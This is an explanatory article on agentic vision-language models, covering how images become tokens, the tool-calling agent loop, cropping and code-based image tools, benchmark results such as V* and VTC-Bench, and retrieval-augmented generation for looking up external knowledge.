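# Agentic vision-language models: systems that see, call tools and reason over outside knowledge

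## What an agentic vision-language model is

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can show it a photograph and ask what is in it, or give it a chart and ask for the total of one column. These models grew out of the image-captioning systems of the 2010s and reached a wide public in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload pictures. In their basic form, they answer a question about an image in a single step.

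An agentic vision-language model can take actions before it answers, such as enlarging a corner of the image, running a short program, searching the web or clicking a button in a piece of software. It receives the result of each action and then chooses what to do next. It is called "agentic" because the model itself decides which tool to call, when to call it and when to stop.

### From pixels to tokens

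A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To generate text, it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A picture contains no tokens, so a vision-language model needs a front end that converts the picture into tokens.

The usual front end has two parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector that reflects both the patch and its surroundings. Developers often take the encoder ready-made from a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts and released in 2021. Its vectors have the wrong length for the language model, so a second part, the projection, converts them. In LLaVA, an early open model, the projection was a single matrix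 of trainable numbers. The results are image tokens, and the language model processes them in the same sequence as the words of the question. (Other designs exist: Google DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, feeds the image features into extra layers inside the language model.)

Alibaba's Qwen2-VL merges every two-by-two block of image patches into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 1,120 by 840 pixels has 80 by 60 patches, or 4,800, which become 1,200 tokens. The language model works from those 1,200 vectors and has no access to the pixels. A word that measures 56 by 28 pixels, such as one on a distant sign, gets about two tokens. If the encoder lost the spelling, later reasoning can't recover it, and the model would need a new image.

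Qwen2-VL also keeps the row and column of every image token, and its training data pairs objects with the coordinates of boxes drawn around them. This matters because a model has to write down where the sign is to get a closer look at it.

### The agent loop

According to *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single look at the image is not enough to answer questions that depend on fine visual detail, an unfamiliar person or object, or knowledge about the world that needs checking. In each case the model lacks information, and the agent loop can fetch it.

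The model receives an image $I$ and a question $Q$. At step $i$, it has a history $h_i$ and outputs an action $T_i$. A tool carries out the action and returns an observation $O_i$. The action and observation are then appended to the history.

$$h_1 = (I, Q), \qquad T_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i), \qquad O_i \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot \mid h_i, T_i), \qquad h_{i+1} = h_i \oplus (T_i, O_i)$$

After $n$ steps, the model writes its answer $Y$ instead of calling another tool. The whole sequence, $(I, Q, T_1, O_1, \ldots, T_n, O_n, Y)$, is the trajectory. This form follows *Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026), but with different letters.

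The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which assigns a probability to everything it might write next, given the history. The subscript $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, which are set by training. These stay fixed throughout the loop, so the model gains new information only by reading what is added to the history. $\mathcal{E}$ denotes the tools and whatever lies behind them. The formula treats its output as partly random because a live search engine may return different pages on different days. The number of steps, $n$, also varies and can be zero.

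Each action normally starts with a chain of thought, which is text in which the model works through a problem before it commits to a decision. This helps because the model predicts every token from the ones before it, so an intermediate result it writes down becomes input for what follows. In the agent loop, the chain stops at each tool call and resumes when the observation arrives. Long and colleagues therefore split the action into the reasoning $r_i$ and the call $c_i = (t_i, a_i)$, a tool together with its arguments. Notation conflicts between papers. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), for example, $T_i$ means the thought alone and $A_i$ means the action.

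"When to stop" also needs qualifying, because the model chooses its stopping point within limits set by others. Every such model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies the tools, manages the memory and sets those limits. *SenseNova-MARS* (Chng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) allows ten turns in training and counts a run that reaches the limit without an answer as wrong.

### What a tool call looks like

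The model requests a tool by writing text in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs the tool. *EAA* (2026), a system in which vision-language models operate instruments for analysing materials, has a typical arrangement. A tool manager keeps a register of callable tools with a schema for each. When the model returns a call, the software parses it and runs the right tool with the arguments the model supplied.

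A schema is a short description that the model reads at the start. For a tool that crops images it might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "image_crop",
  "description": "Return an enlarged view of one region of an image.",
  "parameters": {
    "image_index": "which image to crop; 0 is the user's image",
    "left, top, right, bottom": "edges of the region, each from 0.0 to 1.0"
  }
}
```

And a call to it:

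```
{
  "name": "image_crop",
  "arguments": {"image_index": 0, "left": 0.60, "top": 0.10,
                "right": 0.85, "bottom": 0.30}
}
```

The arguments are an image index and a box in coordinates from 0 to 1, as in the crop tool that Chng and colleagues use. Markers have to show the harness where a call begins and ends. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, found two conventions. Some developers give each tool its own pair of markers, and others use one generic pair around structured text that names the tool, like the text above.

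A tool call with simple arguments can return a detailed observation. In one example from *OpenVLHarness* (2026), the model passes a tool only the names of three photographs. The tool returns a text summary of where the camera stood for each (the third about 0.7 metres behind the first and 0.5 metres to its left) and a new map of the positions, which the harness stores as a further image for later calls. Some interfaces that follow OpenAI's format don't accept images in a tool's response, so the tools in *EAA* save the picture to disk and return the file's location.

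Another model may also process an observation before the agent sees it. For example, the text-search tool of Chng and colleagues uses a separate language model to summarise the top five results.

### An example: who opened that night?

Suppose a user uploads a 1,120 by 840 pixel photograph of the right-hand part of a concert stage. It shows a singer turned half away and, above the lighting rig, a fabric banner too small to read at a glance. The user asks, "Who opened that night?" The opening act had already left the stage, so the answer isn't in the photograph.

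The model's first action, $T_1$, is a remark that the banner may name the tour, followed by the crop call printed above. The region measures 280 by 168 pixels and took up 60 tokens in the original image. The tool enlarges it fourfold in each direction and returns the result, $O_1$, which takes up 960 tokens. The model reads the name of a tour from the enlarged image.

A tour has many nights, and the model still has to find the right one. So $T_2$ is a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web, and $O_2$ is a handful of pages with thumbnails. One page shows the same stage set and gives a hall and a date. $T_3$ is a text search for the tour, the date and the words "support act". $O_3$ contains a review that names the opening band. The model answers with that name after three calls, so $n = 3$.

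*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 311 tasks like this one. Some ask about what happened just before or after the moment in the picture, including line-ups. Tao, Teng and colleagues report that systems often confuse events that look alike. That could happen with the concert photo: if the band played the same hall two nights running with different openers, the image search may well have found the wrong night, and nothing in the later steps would reveal it.

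The order of the steps is typical. *MM-ContextFold* (2026) describes a common trajectory that starts with a rough description of the image, then uses visual search to identify an entity or a source page, and then relies increasingly on text. But Tao and colleagues saw agents succeed by searching, cropping and checking in different orders. A model that recognised the tour from the lighting could skip the crop.

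### Who decides the next step

Four kinds of system could receive the concert photo, and people use the word "agent" loosely for three of them.

A plain vision-language model maps an image $v$ and a question $q$ directly to an answer $y$. Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, write this as a function, $\mathcal{M}: (v, q) \mapsto y$. Such a model would have to recall the opening act from its weights or guess.

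In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the steps in advance. The code might always run an image search on the whole photo, summarise the top ten results, and give those summaries to the model along with the question. The model may do a lot of work at each step, but its output never changes which step comes next. Yao and colleagues write this as a chain of functions, $f_T \circ f_{T-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x_1)$, where each $f_i$ is the same model with a different handwritten prompt. Confusingly, they call such systems "MLLM agents" (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model) and reserve "agentic MLLMs" for models that choose their own actions.

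A prompted model is given descriptions of the tools and can choose which to use, without any further training. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) prompts a model from Google's Gemini Flash family this way. The model receives the image, the question and a set of drawing and cropping tools, but no worked examples, and can make up to ten rounds of tool calls before it answers.

Developers train the last kind on trajectories of the loop itself, mostly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect worked examples and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce them. For the smallest of their three models, Chng and colleagues used about 3,000 trajectories, which one commercial model wrote and another checked. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times without an example to copy. A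 scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Chng and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.5 for keeping to the required format. *CodeV* (2025) combines the two methods in the common way. Fine-tuning first teaches the basic patterns of calling tools and using their output, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that was not in the examples.

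Chng and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in three of the four ways on seven benchmarks that call for searching. It averaged 29.24 per cent without tools, 51.52 with tools and a prompt, and 64.20 after reinforcement learning with the tools. Part of the last gain may come from practice on similar questions, since the training data included the training set of one of the seven benchmarks. But that can't explain all of it, because the score also rose by 20 points on MMSearch, which was not in the training data.

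Letting a model choose its own tool calls doesn't always help. The older and weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved on average when Chng and colleagues prompted it with tools, but it got worse on two of the seven benchmarks. On a test by Tao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored zero without search and 13.5 per cent when a fixed pipeline gave it image-search results. When it ran its own searches, it scored only 6.1 per cent and made 421 invalid image-search calls. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, improved from 19.3 per cent with the pipeline to 36.0 per cent when it chose its own searches. The two models differ in many ways besides their experience with tools, so this comparison proves little about training, but it does show that some models do better when a programmer fixes the order of steps.

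Prompted and trained systems are harder to separate than the four-way division suggests. Chng and colleagues didn't fine-tune their two larger models because the underlying Qwen3-VL models were already good at using tools, so the "prompted" score of 51.52 doesn't come from prompting alone. Makers of current commercial models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the prompt. The definition used here therefore covers both kinds of system and depends only on who makes the decisions.

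Yao and colleagues also count generalisation across domains among the defining features of an agentic model. It seems better to measure generalisation than to make it part of the definition. When Chng and colleagues trained their smallest model only on tasks of close visual inspection, it scored 54.09 per cent on MMSearch, compared with 59.06 per cent when search tasks were included. Both versions chose their own steps, even though the first was worse at searching.

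### Hard cases

As a practical test, a system is agentic if and only if different text from the model could have led to a different sequence of tool calls under the same harness.

An application that reads printed text off every uploaded image, then passes the text and image to a vision-language model, is not agentic because the model doesn't choose whether to run the text recognition. This is true even if the model depends entirely on the text and the system is excellent. The system would be agentic if the same text-recognition program were a tool the model could choose whether to call. Mixed designs, with a compulsory first step and free choice afterwards, are common and count as agentic from the point where the choice begins.

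A chatbot that searches the web on every query is harder to classify because it could work in two ways. In one, the harness runs the search before the model sees the question. Chng and colleagues describe older retrieval systems this way, as fixed workflows that often retrieve too much. In the other, the model is free to answer directly but searches every time anyway. The second chatbot is agentic by the definition, and training can push a model toward this behavior. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) followed questions that a text-only search agent answered correctly with at most two calls early in its reinforcement learning. Late in training, the agent made substantially more calls on the same questions, and noisy search results had made some of its answers wrong. You can tell the two kinds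 of chatbot apart by reading the harness, or often by asking a question that needs no search, such as what two plus two is.

A neural network that turns a robot's camera images into motor commands many times a second acts and observes in a loop, but it doesn't write requests for other software to execute or produce an answer in words. Calling it an agentic vision-language model would stretch the term to cover most of robotics. *AgenticNav* (2026), a system that follows spoken-style directions such as a route through a building, fits the term. Its vision-language model sees colour views and a small map, and it has four tools: one to query depth, one to recall earlier observations, one to move to a place and one to stop. The harness withholds the depth images, so the model must call the depth tool to find out how far away a doorway is. The model chooses which tool to use, and the software underneath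 handles the low-level steering.

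## Enlarging, marking and measuring the image

Cropping, as in the concert example, is the most common way for a model to get more out of an image than it did at first look. Other tools turn the image upright, draw on it or measure something in it. All of these tools work on an image the model already has, so they help when the answer is in the image but hard to extract.

### What one look loses

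A phone photo might be 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, it would take about 15,300 tokens, so many systems shrink large images first. Suppose a system shrinks this one to 1,000 by 750 pixels, or about 960 tokens. A sign that was 60 pixels wide is now 15 pixels wide, roughly half the width of one token. If the sign has ten letters, each letter shrinks from six pixels wide to one and a half, which is too few to tell an E from an F.

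The crop tool works on the original file, which the harness still has. The model can see something like a sign on the right, so it requests the box from (600, 200) to (700, 275) in the small copy. The tool multiplies these coordinates by four, cuts a 400 by 300 pixel piece out of the original and enlarges it to 1,000 by 750. The sign is now 150 pixels wide and spans more than five tokens. Enlarging adds no detail, so the sign still has only 60 columns of real information, four times what the small copy had. The small copy and the crop together use about 1,900 tokens, an eighth of what the full photo would have used.

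Cropping the concert photo spread the selected area's pixels over sixteen times as many tokens, which gave the encoder more room to represent them. The crop added no pixels, because the photo was 1,120 pixels wide and had already reached the model at full size.

Cropping helps only if the model can see enough in the first look to choose the right region. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to zoom in on images. In early attempts, it tended not to zoom and often chose poor regions when it did. Cropping also restores less detail when the system allows many image tokens from the start. The official test settings for DeepEyes allow 16,384 image tokens, enough to fit the whole 4,000-pixel photo without shrinking it. This may partly explain why the model scored about the same with and without its zoom tool in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data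 Selection* (2026).

### The operations

Crop-and-zoom tools differ in small ways. The one in DeepEyes takes a list of boxes and returns all the crops at once. The one in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a single box, a label for the object and the number of the image to crop, so a model can crop an earlier crop. For video, the equivalent of cropping is selecting a frame, and the model in *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has one operation for each.

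Rotating a crooked photo or enhancing the contrast of a faint one makes its text readable. Rotation is hard because the model has to supply the angle. In *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) rotated training images by 30 to 335 degrees and asked a model to write code to straighten them. The model got most of them wrong unless they told it the true angle.

A model can draw on the image, for example by adding a line to a geometry figure or a box around each object already counted. The marked image goes back to the model, which can then see a relationship it would otherwise have to track in words. But the marks help only if they are in the right place. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drew circles and lines at guessed coordinates without first running a tool to locate the objects, so the drawing added no information about where they were.

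Object detection and depth estimation use a second neural network. An object detector returns a box for each object it finds, with a name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A depth estimator gives each pixel a number for how near that part of the scene is to the camera. Many estimators give only relative depth, so they can show that a chair is nearer than a table but not how many metres separate them. Unlike a crop, which contains only what was in the photo, these outputs are estimates and can be wrong.

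Simpler measurements need no second network. To count red cars, for example, a program can select the pixels within a range of red, group those that touch and count the groups. This works fairly well if no two cars overlap in the picture. A model can call ready-made functions for each step or write the program itself.

### From prompted models to o3

The first systems of this kind used no special training. In MM-ReAct, from 2023, researchers at Microsoft prompted ChatGPT to call outside vision models and reason over their output. VisProg and ViperGPT, from the same year, had a language model write a whole program. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* that VisProg gave GPT-3 example programs to imitate, and that ViperGPT gave the code-writing model Codex a list of the functions it could use.

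GPT-3 and Codex accept only text, so they wrote their programs without seeing the picture. They also wrote them before any tool had run, so a program could branch on a result ("if the detector finds no dog, return no"), but the model couldn't change its plan after an unexpected one. Visual Sketchpad, from 2024, came closer to the present loop. It prompted a GPT model that accepts images to draw on the picture, look at the drawing and continue reasoning.

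Researchers were also training models for visual search, the task of finding a small object in a large image. According to *InSight-doc* (2026), these early models relied on outside detectors or scripted workflows and usually ran a single, fixed round of search.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was trained to use image operations as part of its reasoning. It could crop a photo in the middle of its chain of thought, examine the crop, and then crop again or rotate. OpenAI called this "thinking with images". On V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large photos, Zheng and colleagues list o3 at 95.7 per cent and the older GPT-4o at 66.0. The two models differ in much more than their image tools, so the tools can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI didn't publish how it had trained o3, but open attempts to reproduce the behaviour soon followed, including *DeepEyes* in May.

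### A menu of tools or free code

Most of the early reproductions gave the model few tools. DeepEyes can only zoom, while Pixel Reasoner can also select frames. Mini-o3, from September 2025, also has zoom as its only image tool, as *LogT* (2026) notes, and its developers focused on longer searches. During reinforcement learning they used over-turn masking, which *InSight-o3* (2025) credits with encouraging the model to take many turns.

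Thyme has no menu. The model writes Python, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment for running code, executes it. For a tilted, faded sign it might write this:

```
from PIL import Image, ImageEnhance
img = Image.open(image_path)
sign = img.crop((2400, 800, 2800, 1100))
sign = sign.rotate(12, expand=True)
sign = ImageEnhance.Contrast(sign).enhance(1.8)
sign = sign.resize((sign.width * 2, sign.height * 2))
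processed_path = "sign.png"
sign.save(processed_path)
```

That single call performs four operations, only two of which a zoom-only model could do. The model can also do arithmetic through the same channel.

Zhang and colleagues found that models of Thyme's size, around 7 billion parameters, often wrote broken code. The models got the indentation wrong, tried to crop past the edge of the image or left out the command to output the result. The sandbox that runs the code repairs much of this. It reformats the code, finds variables with "box" or "coord" in their names and trims their values to fit the image. It also keeps variables from one call to the next. To protect the machine, it stops any program after ten seconds and rejects code that contains operations such as "remove" or "rename", a check that is better at preventing accidents than at stopping an attacker.

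*DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on models of the same size. On V\*, DeepEyes scored 85.6 per cent and Thyme 82.2. On HR-Bench 4K, another test with high-resolution images, Thyme led by 77.0 to 75.1. So free code didn't clearly beat a single zoom tool at finding small things, which is the task a zoom tool is designed for.

These scores also depend on who runs the test. Zheng and colleagues reported that DeepEyes reached 90.1 per cent accuracy on V\*, up from 71.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. Hong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first DeepEyes, list 85.6 per cent for DeepEyes and 78.5 for the same starting model. The gain shrinks from 19 points to 7, mostly because the starting model scored higher.

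### Images the model makes itself

The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts these systems into three stages of growing autonomy, using the example of fitting a new sofa into a cluttered room. At the first stage, the model picks from a fixed set of outside tools. It might run a distance estimator, find that the gap is 1.5 metres wide and conclude that a two-metre sofa won't fit. At the second, it writes a program that draws a floor plan and tries out different arrangements. At the third, it generates a picture of the room with the sofa in place and checks it for problems such as a blocked path. Su and colleagues add that the stages aren't strictly a sequence, and a system can use more than one.

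In the third stage, the model makes the image with its own weights and no outside software, so this isn't tool use. The best argument for counting it as tool use is that the image enters the history just as a crop does, and later reasoning can build on it. But that is also true of every sentence in a chain of thought, and nobody calls those tool calls. A crop can also recover letters that were lost when the photo was shrunk, while a generated image can draw only on the weights and what the model has already taken in, so the model has to make up any letters it couldn't read before.

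Su and colleagues are more hopeful about using generated images to check plans, arguing that a physically implausible plan will produce a nonsensical image. That seems too optimistic, because an image generator can easily shrink a two-metre sofa a little to fit a 1.5-metre gap, and the result would look fine. The floor plan is safer because the program has to use the measured lengths.

Images that a model generates can still help when a task requires imagination. Mirage, a 7-billion-parameter model that produces internal image representations while it reasons, scored 88 per cent on a jigsaw task, the best earlier result that Janjua and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues also consider generated images useful for things like auxiliary lines in geometry, but say they lose fine detail and take a long time to make.

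A model's request to a separate image generator is one borderline case. It is a tool call by the definition, but the returned image is no more evidence about the real room than a picture the model made itself.

### Chaining the operations

Real photos often need several operations in a row. To measure a bar in a faded chart, a model may first have to rotate, sharpen and crop the image. VTC-Bench tests this with 680 problems and 32 tools from OpenCV, a standard library for image processing. The reference solutions average five steps, and the longest have ten. Zhu and colleagues ran 19 models in up to three ways: without tools, with code, and with a fixed interface that offers the 32 tools as separate functions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each of seven of these models.

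| Model | No tools | Code | Fixed interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 44.41 | 51.18 | 51.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.03 | 44.56 | 40.74 |
| GPT-4o | 24.26 | 31.62 | 33.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Instruct) | 36.32 | 33.68 | 34.85 |
| DeepEyes | 26.47 | 27.06 | 29.26 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 24.85 | 30.00 | 23.38 |
| Thyme | 27.35 | 28.82 | 27.06 |

Gemini-3.0-Pro had the highest score but failed almost half the problems. Neither code nor the fixed interface was better for every model. Each small model did best with the format it had trained on, which was the interface for DeepEyes and code for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. The differences for DeepEyes and Thyme were only 15 and 12 problems, but DeepEyesV2 solved 45 more problems with code than with the interface. DeepEyesV2 seems to have learned to use tools in one format rather than in general.

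Tools helped most where a rough operation was enough. With code, Gemini-3.0-Pro rose from 27 to 37 correct out of 50 on reading degraded text, but fell from 36 to 31 out of 85 on counting. Zhu and colleagues think quantitative tasks are difficult because they need precisely chosen settings, and a colour range that is slightly off will merge two objects or miss one.

The models also made many unproductive calls. GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2 calls per problem with the interface, but only 2.2 were part of the chain that produced its answer. Gemini-3.0-Flash averaged 1.9 calls and scored ten points higher. The 2.2 figure somewhat understates the number of useful calls, because Zhu and colleagues trace the chain backwards from the final output, which would exclude a crop that ruled out one corner of the image. Still, it's hard to believe that the other eleven calls were useful exploration. Telling three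 of the models which tools the reference solution used improved their scores only modestly, so picking the right tools is just part of the difficulty.

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 open-ended tasks marked against detailed rubrics. About half are conversations over several turns. The best model in October 2025, a version of GPT-5 with extended reasoning, passed 18.68 per cent of them. OpenAI's models gained from manipulating the images, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. The gap between the top scores on VisualToolBench and VTC-Bench is a poor guide to which is harder, because most VTC-Bench problems are multiple choice and models can get some right by guessing. All of these commercial models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

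DeepEyesV2 writes code to crop or mark the image or to calculate, and it can search the web with text or with the whole image. Hong and colleagues found that it mostly crops on V\*, does arithmetic on charts and searches when the question needs outside facts. They also built RealX-Bench, a set of 300 questions that need perception, search and reasoning in various mixtures. DeepEyesV2 scored 28.3 per cent, compared with 19.0 for DeepEyes, 46.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and 70.0 for humans.

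Search accounts for much of DeepEyesV2's lead over DeepEyes, which had no search tool. On the questions annotators marked as hard to search, DeepEyesV2 scored 28.9 per cent and DeepEyes 12.8. Both scored 19.5 per cent on the questions marked as hard to see. DeepEyesV2 could write any image operation, while DeepEyes could only zoom, but this gave DeepEyesV2 no apparent advantage on those questions.

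### What a tool should return

A depth estimator normally returns a picture in which brightness or colour stands for distance. People read such a picture easily, but a vision-language model has to pass it through the same encoder as any other image. Janjua and colleagues tested whether giving the depth information as text would work better, using HardBLINK, in which the model has to say which of three, four or five marked points in a photo is nearest to the camera. GPT-5 Mini scored 52.42 per cent with the photo alone, 65.05 with a depth map added as an image, and 81.45 when the same depth map came as text.

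To make the text, a program lays a grid over the depth map, where larger values mean nearer. For each cell, it records the centre's coordinates, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the lowest and highest depth values. On a ten-by-ten grid, the entry for cell 37 might give its centre as (650, 350) and its depths as 0.61 to 0.68. The program also compares neighbouring cells and writes that cell $a$ is in front of cell $b$ if the average depth value of $a$ is higher by more than a small margin $\tau$. GPT-5 Mini needed no training to use this text.

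Janjua and colleagues chose one tool for each task and ran it every time, so the model made no decisions about tools and the study did not test an agent. In the text condition, they also gave the model the written coordinates of the marked points. It is unclear from their description whether the runs with the depth picture included these coordinates. If they didn't, only the model with the picture had to find the points by eye.

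Coordinates alone can produce a high score. On another task, matching a point in one photo to the same point in a second, the supplement to *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* reports that a simple rule scored 85 per cent by ignoring both photos and picking the candidate with the closest coordinates. GPT-5 Mini scored 76.74 per cent with the photos alone and 94.19 per cent with the tool's matches as text, so nearly half of the improvement could have come from coordinates without any help from the tool.

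The depth numbers do seem to matter in their own right, though. Janjua and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini could use precise depths but couldn't read them off a depth map. When they asked it to write out the map as a grid of depths, it ranked the cells reasonably well on a three-by-three grid, but on finer grids its ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. When they gave the model its own grids for the five-point questions, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent however fine the grid was. With the correct grids in the same format, accuracy rose as the grid got finer.

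Janjua and colleagues also tried the text in Visual Sketchpad, where the model does choose its own tools. Average accuracy on HardBLINK rose from 63.71 to 81.45 per cent, although they again added a tool that supplied the points' coordinates.

A raw picture from a tool can even lower a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.12 per cent on judging which way a camera had moved, but only 33.83 per cent when it also received a colour-coded map of the motion. It scored 63.91 per cent when it received the same information as text. But the text version does much of the visual work before the model starts. It is a grid of cells labelled "left" or "right", and the answer is usually the more common label, which a few lines of ordinary code could find.

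Returning measurements as text works when the developer knows in advance what people will ask, because the text contains only what the developer chose to measure. A grid of depths doesn't help someone who wants to know what a sign says, so for that question the tool has to return the pixels.

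## Stored knowledge and knowledge that is looked up

External knowledge is information that is in neither the model's weights nor the user's input and that the model fetches while it works. The model needed it to find out who opened the concert, because no crop of the concert photo could have shown that. People easily confuse external knowledge with stored knowledge, information already in the image, or the result of a computation, since any of these can supply the missing piece of an answer.

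A model can use a tool without drawing on external knowledge. If a user photographs a street sign and asks for the name of the street, the model may have to crop the photo to read the sign, but the answer is already in the image. If a user asks for the total of a receipt whose bottom edge is missing, the model may run a program to calculate it, but the total follows entirely from the prices on the receipt.

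Whether a piece of knowledge is stored or external depends on the model. A model that learned in training to recognize a rare bird by its appearance can name it from memory, while one that didn't has to find a matching picture in a field guide or on the web. A newer model may therefore recall facts that an older one had to look up.

Today's price for a pair of headphones in a photo is external knowledge for every model, because training ended before today. A model may recall an old price, which may still be right, but it can't confirm that from its weights.

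*Beyond Readability* (2026) describes a task in which a model must name a book's author from a degraded picture of the cover. The model can read the author's name if it is legible. Otherwise, it may still be able to identify the title from other visual cues, then get the author from stored knowledge or from a catalogue of titles and authors. It seems best to count the catalogue entry as external knowledge, even though the name was printed on the cover, because the name can no longer be recovered from the pixels.

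### One lookup, step by step

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder network turned every chunk into a vector in advance. When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The similarity score of a chunk $z$ for a question $x$ is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

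$$s(x, z) = \mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)$$

The score is high when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. An index finds the chunks with the highest scores without comparing the question with all 21 million, and Lewis and colleagues kept the best five or ten. They turned the scores into probabilities, with $P(z \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{s(x,z)}$. The language model then reads the question together with each chunk and gives every possible answer $y$ a probability. The final probability of an answer is a sum over the chunks:

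$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} P(z \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, z)$$

For example, suppose the question is how old Dominus Flevit is, a church in Jerusalem that dates from 1955. The search returns two chunks. The first is about Dominus Flevit and scores 2, and the second is about another church, from 1924, and scores 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the chunks get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the model gives "1955" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first chunk and 0.05 after reading the second. The total for "1955" is then $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.05 \approx 0.67$. If "1924" gets 0.01 and 0.85, its total is about 0.24, so the model correctly answers "1955".

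If the two scores were swapped, "1955" would fall to 0.28 and "1924" would rise to 0.62. The model would read each chunk as well as before, but it would give the wrong year because the search ranked the wrong church first.

The RAG system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 44.5 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A model without access to documents scored 34.5 per cent, even though it had 11 billion weights and the part of the RAG system that wrote the answers had only 400 million. Stored knowledge still contributed to the RAG system's score, since it correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer.

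An agentic model usually doesn't compute this sum. It reads all the returned passages at once, so there are no separate probabilities to inspect.

A photo can also serve as the query. CLIP places images and texts in the same vector space, so a system can compare a photo with other photos or with page titles. The usual score is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, which depends only on their directions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, used a weighted version to compare a photo and question with the pictures and titles of 100,000 Wikipedia entries. They kept the five best matches, took 20 passages for each and passed all 100 to a model that wrote the answer.

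A model that can name the thing in a photo can skip the image search and send a text query. The agent in *Learning to Search* (2026) chooses whether to search and which kind of search to use. It searched by text when it recognised a mountain but lacked a fact about its highest point, and by image when it couldn't confidently identify a dish. It answered a question about one landmark without searching.

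### From common sense to rare facts

Early benchmarks for questions about images needed little knowledge. In one widely used set, crowd workers judged that a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78 per cent of the questions. Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) therefore collected 14,055 questions for *OK-VQA* that can't be answered from the image alone, such as which American president is connected with the stuffed animal in a photo (Theodore Roosevelt, because it is a teddy bear). One of the stronger models of the time scored 26.41 per cent, and adding a component that retrieved articles raised this to only 27.84.

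Most questions in OK-VQA can be answered from common knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave people 500 of them and found that participants could answer 70.8 per cent without a search engine. One question shows a church and asks on which days people most commonly go there. The answer is Sunday, whichever church is shown. Chen and colleagues built the InfoSeek benchmark in response, with questions about the particular church, such as who designed it and in what year it was built. People could answer only 4.4 per cent of InfoSeek's questions without searching.

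Models also scored much lower on InfoSeek. PaLI-X, a large vision-language model from Google, scored 66.1 per cent on OK-VQA but only 22.1 on InfoSeek's automatically generated questions and 10.8 on those written by people, even after training on InfoSeek data. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the questions need the image by giving them to PaLM, a text-only model. PaLM still scored 23.8 per cent on OK-VQA and 31.5 on ViQuAE, a benchmark that pairs trivia questions with photos. Some questions, such as "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?", can be answered without the picture. PaLM scored 5.6 on the human-written part of InfoSeek.

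*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) presents 221,000 question-and-answer pairs about detailed properties of things such as particular species and landmarks. A PaLI model that had led on OK-VQA scored 13.0 per cent on these questions, and retrieving information from a knowledge base improved the results.

Because models keep storing more knowledge, a question that needs a search today may not need one next year. Newer benchmarks include checks for this. For *InterLV-Search*, Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026) had several strong models attempt the open-web questions without searching and selected a set on which the models did badly.

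### Identifying the thing first

A text question usually names its subject. A question about a photo refers to "this church", and the system has to work out which church before it can find the right page. Suppose it identifies the church 70 per cent of the time. When it does, it finds the right page 80 per cent of the time, and when it has the right page, it reads off the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is

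$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.504,$$

or about half, even though no single step fails more than three times in ten.

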